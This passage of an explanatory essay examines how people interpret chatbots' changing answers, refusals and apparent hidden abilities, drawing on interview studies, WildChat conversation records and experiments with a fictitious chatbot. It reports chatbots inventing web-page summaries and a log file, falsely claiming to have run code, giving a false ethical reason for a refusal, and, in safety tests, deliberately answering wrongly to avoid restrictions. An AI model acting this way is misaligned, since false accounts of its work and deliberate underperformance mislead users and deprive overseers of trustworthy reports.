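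The participants were right that wording matters, as experiments by Faghih and colleagues showed, but trial and error is a poor way to find out which wording helps. Suppose a chatbot has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, however the user phrases it. A user gets a wrong answer, adds "think like an expert" and asks again. If the new answer is right, the user will probably credit the added words, even though repeating the original question would have worked just as often. To learn whether the phrase helps, the user would have to try both versions many times and compare the results. The participants' strategies may have conflicted because people kept whichever change happened to come before a good answer, but the interviews did not test this.

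Rewording can also lead a user to the answer they already expected. If the chatbot is guessing between yes and no, someone who keeps rephrasing until it says yes has an 87.5% chance of getting that answer within three attempts (1 − 0.5³), whether or not it is correct. They may then believe they have finally asked the question properly.

### Chance, confusion and learning

Some of the Copilot users saw the varying quality of its replies as a kind of lottery. One who asked for suggestions exclaimed that it had returned "a random coffee shop in the middle of Belgium!" This explanation is closer to how sampling works than the search-engine idea, and it leads people to try again. But unlike lottery draws, a chatbot's repeated answers are informative. If it gives the same answer nine times out of ten, that answer is probably not a guess, though it may still be wrong. Lin calls the reply a user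 sees a *sample* from the *distribution* a model has learned. The distribution stays the same as long as the model and its input do.

Another participant said that Copilot was sometimes "completely having a bit of a moment", but that this was quite rare. People say this of a friend who is tired or distracted, and it implies that the problem will pass. Someone who believes it will probably ignore the odd reply or start again. In the American survey, 18% of respondents thought that an AI "hallucination" meant the system getting overwhelmed by too many questions, while 51% knew that it means making things up. Many of the 18% may have been guessing at an unfamiliar word, so the figure is weak evidence that they explain real errors this way. Their answer has some basis, since heavy use of a server can occasionally change a word, but the server does not get confused as a busy person does.

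A few users thought that answers change because the system learns from their messages. Zhang and colleagues interviewed one user who believed ChatGPT had a model personalised to her, because its replies had improved a great deal within one conversation. Another hesitated to share her account in case other people's messages made her model worse. Both had reason to expect better answers over time, and the first could see each improvement as confirmation. But a model's weights do not change during a conversation. Replies can improve because the model receives the earlier messages along with each new one, so the improvement may disappear in a new conversation. A user who thinks the model itself has learned would find that hard to explain.

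### The company steers it

Participants in the Copilot study were wary of hidden advertising, often after a result they had not expected and could not easily explain. They knew companies pay to appear at the top of Google's results and suspected something similar might happen in Copilot. They were more relaxed about links to Microsoft's own pages, which one participant called "just basic business". Another thought that Copilot was not allowed to state an opinion on a politician and so slipped in an article that reflected it.

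*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined more directly whom users blame when a chatbot behaves badly. The researchers interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, most of whom used chatbots at least several times a week. Each participant read 11 short scenarios, each with two possible replies. One reply was neutral, and the other contained manipulative behaviour modelled on real incidents, such as excessive flattery or unrequested product recommendations. Without saying in advance that either reply was manipulative, the interviewers asked whether anything seemed manipulative, which reply the participant preferred, and who was responsible.

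Who participants blamed depended on the scenario. When the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 blamed the company, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody. When it produced a list of apparently invented academic references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. In the flattery scenario, 6 blamed the user, and one of them said that users "just blindly trust" the system. These participants faulted users for believing the reply, whereas people in the Copilot study thought they had asked badly.

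Invented references resemble an ordinary wrong answer more than a false licence does, so people may be readier to see them as a malfunction. A claim to hold a licence looks more like something a company chose or allowed. However, the study used only one scenario for each kind of manipulation, and the difference between 13 and 11 is only two people. The paper also reports that participants recognised the manipulation in 310 of 374 cases, which is inconsistent with its reported average of about 7.5 out of 11, or about 255 cases in total.

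Participants who blamed the company responded in different ways. When the chatbot recommended products, one would have told it that they had no interest in buying anything. Others would have checked the facts elsewhere. After a politically slanted reply, one participant saw no remedy except to stop using the system, because a user cannot change the model. Several found it hard to assign blame. One thought the usual warning that the system may make mistakes put the company "in a grey area". Another suspected just a technical issue.

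Shi and colleagues also found that participants differed on whether the model itself was trying to persuade them. Some thought it was, and others insisted it only predicted text. A third group knew it had no inner states but still described its replies as if it cared or felt disappointed. The researchers had designed the replies to be manipulative, so these reactions do not show how often people suspect the company when an ordinary answer changes.

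### How attribution theory would find the cause

Psychologists call an explanation of why something happened an attribution. In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that people find causes by checking what varies along with the event. Suppose a friend complains about a restaurant. Three comparisons help to show whether the restaurant is bad, the friend is hard to please, or something went wrong that evening:

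- *Consensus* is high if other people complain about the restaurant too.
- *Distinctiveness* is high if the friend seldom complains about other restaurants.
- *Consistency* is high if the friend complains every time they eat there.

If a friend complains about a restaurant on every visit, doesn't complain about other places, and other people complain about this restaurant too, the restaurant is probably bad. If the friend complains on every visit but also complains everywhere else, and nobody else complains about this restaurant, the friend is probably hard to please. If the friend has complained only once in many visits, something about that evening was probably the cause.

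The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that answers yes and then no when asked whether Paris has hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo. Here the chatbot replaces the friend, the question replaces the restaurant, and the event to explain is the change in its answer.

| Does this chatbot waver whenever the user tests it on the question? | Do other chatbots waver on the question? | Does this chatbot waver on other questions? | Probable cause |
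|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The question |
| Yes | No | Yes | The chatbot |
| Yes | No | No | This chatbot's grasp of this subject |
| No, only once | Either | Either | The occasion |

The Olympics question could itself be the cause. Paris hosted its third Games in 2024, so texts written before then count only two, the same number as Tokyo. A model trained on both older and newer texts might therefore give different answers. If the chatbot is the cause, it may be a weak model or have a high temperature setting. If the occasion is the cause, a web search may have returned an unusual page, or the software may have picked an improbable word. The comparisons help narrow the cause to the question, the chatbot or the occasion, but they do not identify the mechanism.

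A single user has one yes and one no, which is not enough to fill in even the first column. To complete the table, they might ask each of three chatbots the same five questions five times, starting a new conversation each time. That would take 75 requests to explain one doubtful answer, and looking up the fact about the Olympics would be quicker. They also cannot see other people's conversations, so they do not know whether the same chatbot consistently answers yes to everyone else.

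*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a study in which several models rated the same presidential actions twice a day on different days. Two runs of the same model on the same day gave opposite verdicts, one favourable and one unfavourable, in less than 1% of cases for Anthropic's Claude models and almost 4% for Google's Gemini. Two different models gave opposite verdicts on the same day in about 4% of cases. Ratings varied more between days than within a day, which the paper attributes mainly to changes in the order of the items from day to day. It recommends checking an important judgment with more than one chatbot and on more than one day.

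On questions like these, a Gemini user should expect a reversal about once in 25 repetitions even if nothing has changed. The same reversal from a Claude model would be better evidence that something had changed, such as the wording or the model version. A user who does not know how often each model reverses itself cannot judge how strongly a reversal suggests such a change.

To conclude that bad answers are their own fault, users would need to know that other people get good answers from the same chatbot and that they themselves also get bad answers from other chatbots. Few people have this information. They may see other people's results on social media, where users probably share prompts that worked more often than prompts that failed. This would make other users look more skilled than they are.

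### Why it matters whether the cause will last

Bernard Weiner, another psychologist, studied how people explain success and failure, for example in an exam. His scheme from the early 1970s treats ability and effort as causes within the person, and task difficulty and luck as causes outside. Ability and difficulty are *stable* causes, which will still be there next time, while effort and luck are *unstable* and can change from one attempt to the next. Students who blame a failure on low ability expect to fail again, while those who blame bad luck or too little effort can expect to do better.

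Weiner's scheme was about people's own achievements, but it extends easily to a chatbot's answers.

| Explanation of a changed answer | Where the cause lies | Will it last? | What the user expects next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system found another source | The sources | Until they change again | The newer answer |
| I asked badly | The user | No, the user can correct it | A better answer to a better prompt |
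| It is a lottery | Chance | No | Either answer |
| It got confused | The system | No | A normal answer |
| The company steers it | The company | Yes | The same slant |
| It does not know this subject | The system | Yes | More unreliable answers on the subject |

Someone who blames a bad answer on their wording, chance or a moment of confusion has no reason to think less of the system. The next attempt looks promising, so they can keep trusting it after many more bad answers. Self-blame preserves trust especially well because the system still looks capable.

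Yet a changed answer often has a stable cause. In the earlier worked example, the chance that the system was guessing rose from 20% to 57% after it gave two conflicting answers. The random choice of words varies each time, but the model's uncertainty about that question persists, so the same model will still be guessing if the user asks again tomorrow.

### What small interview studies can establish

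Interviews with 20 people can show that a belief exists and how it relates to what people do. They are also likely to reveal common beliefs. If one user in ten holds a view, the chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen people holds it is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). For a view that one in fifty holds, the chance falls to 33%.

Studies this small cannot establish how common a belief is. Eight of the 19 people whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought of ChatGPT as a super searcher. If they had been a random sample of users, the true share could plausibly be between about 23% and 64%. None of the 20 Copilot users mentioned using the company's own guidance on prompts, but this would not be surprising even if 10% of all users did so. These calculations understate the uncertainty because none of the samples was random. The Copilot users came from one university, and the participants in the manipulation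 study were all under 30.

Being interviewed can also lead people to form a theory they did not have before. One ChatGPT user told Zhang and colleagues that she had never thought about how ChatGPT worked until they asked. The Copilot users had to say why certain information appeared, and some may have made up an explanation on the spot. People who do this will not necessarily act on their explanation outside the interview.

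Records of real conversations avoid this problem but have others. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found possible misconceptions in 450 of 754 conversations about programming (60%). The researchers had used language models to pick out likely cases before people checked them, so this is not the rate among programmers in general. They also had to infer each belief from what the user typed. A user who asks a chatbot to do something it cannot do may misunderstand the system or may be testing whether it can.

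## Why do some people conclude that the system has hidden abilities?

A user who sees a chatbot do a task once and then fail at it may conclude that it could have done the task both times. Such a user believes in a hidden ability, and the belief can take three forms:

- *A missing ability.* The user thinks the system can do something that it cannot do at all, such as open a web page when it has no connection to the web.
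- *An intermittent ability.* The user thinks the system can do something but does it only some of the time, such as solving a puzzle that it got wrong yesterday.
- *A withheld ability.* The user thinks the system is deliberately keeping back something it can do, a fact it knows or an opinion it holds.

Some users believe the system has an ability that it lacks. Others believe it has an ability that works only some of the time, and they are often right, because randomness in the system's word choice can by itself turn a success into a failure. Still others believe the system is withholding an ability, which is the hardest belief to check because it includes a claim about why the system failed.

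### Programmers who expected abilities their assistant lacked

The clearest evidence that some users believe in abilities a chatbot lacks comes from *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. The paper examines conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Because the chatbot's setup is public, the researchers knew it could not search the web, run programs, produce images or remember earlier conversations. They looked for requests that made sense only if it could do one of these things.

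In 221 of the 450 conversations with a possible misconception, the user seemed to expect the chatbot to read something on the web, often software documentation. One user listed several pages and told it to "read these links carefully and learn from them". In 84 conversations, the user asked it to run code or report a program's exact output.

The chatbot often failed to correct these expectations. An automatic search for phrases such as "I cannot" found an explicit refusal in only 31% of the 450 conversations, although the search missed indirect admissions. Sometimes the chatbot made up a result. When a user asked it to look at a documentation page, it listed "key points from the linked website" that described a different method. Another user asked it to test its code if it could, and it claimed to have done so.

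| What the user expected | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal | Share of users who tried again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 | 25% | 18% |
| Calculating like a calculator | 85 | 26% | 9% |
| Running code | 84 | 36% | 10% |
| Producing images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 63% | 0% |

Users who wanted an image could see that they had not received one, and none of them asked again in a later conversation. A made-up summary of a web page looks like a real one, so users had less reason to stop asking. Other explanations are possible. People whose requests visibly failed may have left, and the researchers identified users by internet address, which is inexact. They also did not count users who asked for a picture and accepted a program that would draw it, and this omission raises the refusal rate for images.

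Correct answers can also support a false belief. When a user asked for a program to analyse a well-known dataset about *Titanic* passengers, the chatbot used the right column names without opening the file, presumably because they appeared often in its training text. For an obscure weather dataset, it invented some of the column names. When that program crashed, the chatbot told the user to make sure those columns existed. Someone who saw only the *Titanic* answer could reasonably have concluded that the chatbot could read files on the web.

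Asking the chatbot what it can do is not a reliable check either. One user playing a chess-like game with it asked it to choose the moves by calling a random function. It reported that the function had returned the number 3. When the user pressed it on how it had done this, it replied that its numbers had been "purely hypothetical examples".

Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so some of these expectations would be correct today. But products that look similar can differ in what they can do, and a user who switches between them may keep expectations that no longer hold.

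Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, describe a broader form of the same error. A *social misattribution* happens when someone gives a speaker a role that requires abilities the speaker lacks. Their example is a popular insect-biology teacher who has to teach music history. He plays the clarinet and has read a few books, and he lets his students believe he is an expert by giving vague but credible answers. Similarly, a user who treats a chatbot as a financial adviser may assume it has a good adviser's abilities, including knowing when it needs more information. The paper makes a theoretical argument and does not measure how often people make the error.

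### What one success or one failure shows

In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what speakers know of their language, from *performance*, what they say on a given occasion. A tired person who makes a grammatical slip still knows the grammar. For a chatbot, competence is what it could do under suitable conditions, and performance is the answer it gives this time. People who think a chatbot has an intermittent ability believe that its competence exceeds its performance.

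One success shows that the system can produce a right answer, but not how often or by what method. A right answer to a yes-or-no question shows very little, because a guess is right half the time. A long program that works is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, but the model may have reproduced it from its training text and be unable to write a slightly different one. The *Titanic* example has the same problem, because the model did not get the right column names by reading the file.

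One failure is weak evidence that an ability is absent. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged a success rate of roughly 35% on the *Benchmarks in Leipzig* questions it solved at least once. A model with a 35% success rate would fail three times in a row 27% of the time (0.65³). Even after 20 failures in a row, the success rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Other wordings might also work better, which is why a model can have a high Access@5 and a low Reliable@5.

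A user who has seen one success that was clearly not luck has good reason to believe the system has an ability that works only some of the time, but not to rely on that ability without checking the answers.

To conclude that the system withheld an ability, the user needs a reason to think that it failed on purpose, and neither a success nor a failure is evidence of that.

### Does "I can't" mean "I won't"?

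Refusals may give some people a reason to suspect hidden abilities, because "I can't" can mean several things. The chatbot may lack a tool, the task may be too hard for the model, or the company may have trained it to decline. Users usually see similar wording in all three cases.

The reason a chatbot gives for refusing can also be wrong. In one of the conversations in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, a user wanted to collect data from a website. The chatbot refused, saying that this "is unethical and against the policies of OpenAI", when the relevant obstacle was that it had no access to the web. The user would naturally conclude that the chatbot was able to do it but unwilling. Companies also train chatbots to decline dangerous requests, and the usual reply is some version of "I can't help with that", even when the model could produce the information.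 People who have got round such a refusal by rephrasing the request have learned that a chatbot can sometimes do what it says it can't.

Some users in the WildChat records did not accept the chatbot's refusals. When it declined to decode a piece of text, one user replied, "You are able to give the output just give it". The chatbot then falsely claimed that it could "run a simulation of the code in my environment". The researchers suggest that insisting may be rational when users know that a chatbot makes things up, since a system that falsely claims abilities might also falsely deny them.

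Insisting produced very different results in two other conversations. One user asked for the answer to a probability question, and the chatbot said it could not run the necessary code and that the calculation was too complex to do by hand. When the user told it to use a standard approximation, it worked through the steps and got about 1.62%. Another user repeatedly asked to see a log file. The chatbot first explained that it had no access to any such file, and that the file's location was only a placeholder from its own earlier example. After more requests, it made up the contents of an example file.

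In both conversations the chatbot refused, the user insisted, and the chatbot produced what the user wanted. It was able to make the approximation, but it could not read the file and invented the contents. A user who had seen only the probability conversation could easily conclude that insisting overcomes a refusal, and then believe the invented contents. These cases show that some people treat a refusal as negotiable, but not how many do, or whether they think the chatbot is unwilling or mistaken about its abilities.

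### Do users think chatbots deceive them?

Few users in the available studies say that a chatbot knew the answer and withheld it. One is the Copilot user who thought the chatbot had slipped in an article to express an opinion it was not allowed to state. In *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States directly about deception. The survey included only people who had said they had received deceptive responses, so it cannot show how common that experience is.

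The word "deceptive" also had a broad meaning in this study, covering false, inaccurate and misleading information, whether or not anyone intended to mislead. The most common kinds were oversimplified answers, which 54% of participants had received, and outdated information (42%). Outdated information does not suggest concealment. An oversimplified answer comes closer to suggesting it, because the chatbot can often give a fuller answer when asked, but short answers may just be its default.

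Half of the participants held ChatGPT's designers responsible for misleading output, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible, and 10% held users responsible. People can blame ChatGPT without believing that it has motives, just as they blame a car for breaking down.

The researchers then interviewed 12 of the participants, which gives better evidence of what they thought was happening. Of the six who offered an explanation for the deceptive answers, three thought ChatGPT tries to give a reply that sounds right, whatever the question. One thought it sometimes misinterprets words in the prompt, and another thought its training data might contain errors. None of these explanations involves ChatGPT hiding a correct answer. The other six found the behaviour strange and weren't sure what caused it. This suggests that belief in withheld abilities is a minority view, though 12 people are too few to estimate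 the minority's size.

### Why unpredictable machines seem to have minds

Deliberately hiding an ability requires a mind, or something like one. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to see a mind in a machine when it is hard to predict.

According to a theory that Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007, people attribute human qualities to things partly because they want to understand, predict and control their surroundings. They know a great deal about human minds, so a mind is a convenient explanation for puzzling behaviour. In Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, Epley gives the example of a car. The driver has no need to explain anything when it starts, but when it doesn't, "then you give it a mind" and get angry at it.

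Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested the theory in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. They first asked 49 students how often their computers had problems and whether the computers appeared to have minds of their own. The two ratings rose together (r = .52). Another 63 students rated whether their computers seemed to have beliefs and desires, and the correlation with problems was weaker (r = .34). These correlations do not show that malfunctions caused the impression, since students who knew less about computers might have had more problems and also been more likely to think computers had minds.

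In one experiment, researchers described the same gadgets to 32 people as either predictable or unpredictable. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some participants read that the owner could program it either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, with no way to choose. Participants rated the gadgets from 1 to 7 on having a mind, intentions, emotions and similar qualities. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. Participants also found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they had not simply rated them higher on everything.

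The difference is small, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale. Most participants did not believe that an alarm clock had a mind. But chatbots reply in fluent language, which gives people much more reason to see a mind in them than in a clock. People also cannot see what causes a chatbot's behaviour, and *Exploring the balance between functionality and aesthetics* lists unobservable causes and unpredictable behaviour as reasons why people see robots as human.

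Waytz and colleagues also found that thinking of an object in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. This may help explain why such beliefs last. A user who decides that a chatbot is being evasive has an explanation for its changing answers, and may feel less puzzled even if the explanation doesn't help them predict the next one.

People are more likely to see an intention behind a machine's odd behaviour when the behaviour benefits the machine. Unpredictability alone does not suggest concealment. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues (2020) had 80 people play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a small humanoid robot. For a quarter of them, the robot cheated in two rounds by changing its hand after losing and announcing that it had won. For the others, it swore, insulted the player or stretched its hand. Players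 in the cheating group spoke 35% of their words during the two rounds when it cheated, while those in the stretching group spoke 7% of theirs during the two rounds when it stretched. Afterwards, the cheating group was more likely than the stretching group to describe the robot as an agent with beliefs, intentions or desires. The written descriptions did not differ significantly between cheating and the two kinds of rudeness.

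Yasuda and colleagues also describe a 2015 experiment by Litoiu and others in which a robot changed its hand to win, lose or tie. People were most likely to see it as an agent when it cheated to win. A robot that cheats to lose is just as surprising, so surprise cannot be the whole explanation. If people react to chatbots the same way, a wrong answer that promotes the company's products should make them more suspicious than one that benefits nobody.

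Cheating can make a machine seem more capable. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (2014), Ullman, Leite and colleagues showed people videos of either a human or a robot playing the board game *Battleship*. The player was honest in one video and cheated in another by moving a ship out of the line of fire. The researchers analysed ratings from 179 viewers on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Intelligence | Trustworthiness |
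|---|---|---|
| Honest human | 4.68 | 5.38 |
| Cheating human | 4.48 | 1.88 |
| Honest robot | 4.95 | 5.63 |
| Cheating robot | 5.22 | 2.36 |

Viewers trusted the cheating robot and the cheating human far less than the honest ones. But they rated the cheating robot as slightly more intelligent than the honest robot, whereas they rated the cheating human as less intelligent than the honest human. The robot's combination of higher perceived ability and lower trust resembles the belief that a chatbot can do more than it admits. Ullman and colleagues suggest that the robot's cheating may have seemed clever because it was unexpected.

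Once people see a machine as an agent with goals, they also tend to expect it to be rational, predictable and consistent, according to *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*. If the machine answers a question correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday, a user who expects consistency may assume that it still knew the answer and conclude that it chose to give a wrong one. The research makes it plausible that users draw this conclusion, but the robot and gadget experiments did not test whether they do.

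The experiments also show that people can attribute an intention to the wrong source. A person outside the room was operating the cheating robot, and the researchers had planned the cheating, so the robot itself did not want to win. Even when people agree that a machine has something like a mind, its behaviour may not reveal what is in that mind. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, give the example of a robot that backs away when a person approaches, which the person might interpret as fear or politeness. A vague reply from a chatbot could likewise suggest ignorance, caution or secrecy.

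### What happens when a chatbot is presented as a companion?

What people hear about chatbots also affects which abilities they think chatbots have. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed this in two experiments with American adults who had no special knowledge of computer science. In November 2024, 470 people either watched a video under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

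Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as knowing and remembering things (5.00, against 4.47 for everyone else) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers had also inferred abilities that the video had not mentioned. The video had a similar effect on 604 new participants in August 2025.

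The participants in the later experiment also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot that was wrong half the time. The videos made no clear difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was between 74% and 77% of the time in every group. But people who attributed greater cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often. Each extra point on the scale went with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta, which is the difference between agreeing 75% of the time and about 78% of the time.

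This link is modest and does not show that the belief caused the reliance. About half of the participants rated language models' capacities after using Theta, so some may have given higher ratings because they had found its answers convincing.

The study found no such link for emotional capacities, which in this experiment included having intentions and holding beliefs. A system would need something like these to withhold an answer on purpose. People who credited language models with more cognitive capacities, such as knowing things and reasoning, relied on Theta more, but there was no sign that seeing the models as having a will of their own made a difference. The researchers did not ask whether anyone thought Theta was hiding something, a suspicion that might well have reduced reliance.

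The machine video made people less likely to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself. Half of its answers did so, for example by saying that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the government has banned diving there. Across all groups, people agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its answer was consistent and 62% when it was not. Among those who had seen the machine video, agreement fell from 87% to 57%. People who think of a chatbot as a machine may be more likely to treat a contradiction as a fault.

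### How reasonable is the suspicion?

There are serious reasons to suspect that a chatbot is holding something back. Its abilities often exceed what a single answer shows. Companies give chatbots instructions that users cannot see and train them to decline some requests they could fulfil. A chatbot's own account of its abilities is unreliable, so its denial does not rule out hidden ones. In tests that safety researchers designed to look for deliberate underperformance, some models have intentionally given wrong answers to questions they could answer, for example when the prompt implied that a high score would lead developers to restrict them. A user who suspects a chatbot of doing this is therefore right that such systems are capable of it.

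The argument against this conclusion is that changing answers, though they often prompt the suspicion, are not evidence for it. Two hypothetical systems show why. One succeeds at a task half the time because its word choice is partly random. The other could succeed every time but holds back at random on half of its attempts. Any given sequence of successes and failures is as likely from one system as from the other. A user who thought beforehand that ordinary error was 20 times as likely as concealment should still think so after seeing any number of mixed results.

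Those odds would shift if the user found a pattern that ordinary error does not explain well. For example, the chatbot might fail mainly when a right answer would hurt the company, or only when the prompt says that a good result will have consequences. Even then, the cause might be an instruction from the company. In that case the company is withholding information rather than the chatbot, much as the researchers decided that the robot would cheat at rock-paper-scissors.

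The suspicion can also lead users to trust the wrong answers. Someone who thinks a chatbot is hiding the truth tends to keep pressing it, and may take whatever it eventually produces as an admission. The user who kept asking for the log file received an invented one. The belief is hard to disprove within a conversation because both a further refusal and a new answer seem to confirm that the chatbot was hiding something.

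## Do people rely on AI more sensibly once they see it contradict itself?

People generally follow an AI system less often after they see it contradict itself. This helps them only if the answers they stop following are mostly wrong. In the two experiments that allow a comparison, people became about equally reluctant to follow right and wrong answers, so they were no better at choosing when to rely on the system.

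### Contradictions within one answer

In 16 think-aloud sessions with ChatGPT in June 2024, Kim and colleagues noticed how much contradictions matter to users. Each participant answered one question on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked but could not search the web themselves. Participants' final answers matched ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right, and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

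Contradictions led some people to look more closely. One participant had to find out whether Tesla presented its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008, then to 2006. The participant checked the individual facts over three more rounds and reached the right answer.

More often, people kept their answer but became more or less sure of it. The participants did the same tasks again with follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Their reasons included ChatGPT repeating its answer, which made them more confident, and changing it, which made them less confident.

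Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 American adults, using Theta, the fictitious chatbot that Chen and colleagues later used in their study of companion videos. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and saw one prepared reply from Theta to each question. Theta was right half the time. Its reply could include an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, and never told participants which of Theta's answers were right.

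| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed with it when it was right | Agreed with it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. When Theta gave neither explanations nor sources (first row), people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The correct answers were surprising, so Theta's errors often matched what people already believed.

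Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, and overall, participants opened one in about a quarter of the cases where Theta offered it. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were also unusually good. They came from the search engine Perplexity, and the researchers found the pages real, relevant and mostly accurate.

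Sources alone produced the most correct answers, but this depends on Theta being wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate chatbot, adding an explanation to the sources would produce more correct answers once the chatbot was right on more than about 57% of questions. With a chatbot that was right on 90%, users would answer 74% of questions correctly with both and 69% with sources alone. However, users who saw both would also accept more of the chatbot's remaining errors.

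Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. The contradictions made participants less likely to agree with a wrong answer, but they still agreed 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

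People agreed with wrong answers about 73% of the time when there was no explanation, only three or four points more often than when the explanation contradicted itself. So the contradictions did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation. The gap could easily be chance, because participants saw a contradictory explanation only 155 times.

The contradictions may not have caused the whole drop from 83.3% to 69.7%. They arose naturally on three of the twelve questions, which people may have found easier than the other nine. The researchers also produced the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why a wrong answer was correct. A model asked to justify a false claim may contradict itself more often than one that makes an ordinary mistake, although the researchers thought the replies resembled those they got by simply asking the question.

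These contradictions also revealed the correct answer. Anyone who compared 213 million with 430 million could see that it was no. Another of Theta's explanations included the claim that skin contains more water than lungs, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Someone who gets a yes one day and a no a few days later has no such clue about which is right.

None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the experiment could not show whether a contradiction would also make people less likely to accept a right answer.

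### Two or three answers side by side

Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, studied contradictions between separate answers. They began by collecting 60 pairs of ChatGPT replies to 20 questions. To get a second reply, they asked the same question again, reworded it, or asked whether the first reply was correct. The replies in a pair differed in one of five ways:

- *Main answer.* The replies give different answers and support them with different details.
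- *Detail volume.* The main answer is the same, but one reply has more supporting details.
- *Detail content.* The main answer and the number of details are the same, but the details differ.
- *Detail expansion.* The details are the same, but one reply says more about some of them.
- *Paraphrasing.* The replies say the same thing in different words.

Lee and colleagues call all five "inconsistencies", and paraphrasing was the most common. Only replies with different main answers are sure to contradict each other. A user who asks twice and gets different details may have received two incomplete but accurate replies.

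For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 252 people in Britain and the United States and asked them all which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages by an AI assistant called "Infomigo". Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which is correct, or Germany. The researchers had edited the passages to make much the same case for either country, based on the importance of universities and research institutions. Participants then answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's capacity from 1 to 7.

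People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity 0.16 standard deviations lower and scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on comprehension. Both effects are small. The drop in ratings would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 44th.

The gain in comprehension appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as the share of passages that were correct and whether the first passage was correct. Before that adjustment, people who read consistent passages and people who read conflicting ones had similar average scores. One of the three questions also asked for the main answer, so a higher score partly means that more people chose the right country. The gain was largest on that question, at 0.24 standard deviations. It was 0.15 on a question about a detail that the passages worded differently, and there was no clear gain on a question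 about a detail that was the same in every passage.

Some participants did describe reading more carefully. One said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

Conflict between passages improved comprehension by 0.11 standard deviations for people given two passages but had no significant effect for those given three. Lee and colleagues suggest that people with three passages mostly went with the majority, and that the extra reading may have made them skim. One participant was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Two conflicting passages have no majority, so readers have to compare the passages or use what they already know.

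The researchers also resampled their data to simulate systems that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. Two passages gave better comprehension than one at every accuracy level, while three gave worse. The researchers recommend that a system show two answers if it often makes mistakes, and one if it is right more than about 90% of the time. A single question about Nobel prizes is limited evidence for this advice. People might handle three short answers to an arithmetic problem differently from three paragraphs about universities.

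Participants disagreed about what the conflict meant. Most of those who commented thought a system that gave two answers could not really understand the subject. One was "not sure it had the best grasp on things". Others thought it did understand, because the reasoning in each passage was logical. One of them saw the lack of a conclusion as a problem but said "the reasoning behind it seemed sound".

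Some participants chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent. But each passage made sense by itself, and if a system can make an equally sensible case for the United Kingdom and for Germany, the quality of its argument doesn't help anyone decide between them.

### Ten answers at once

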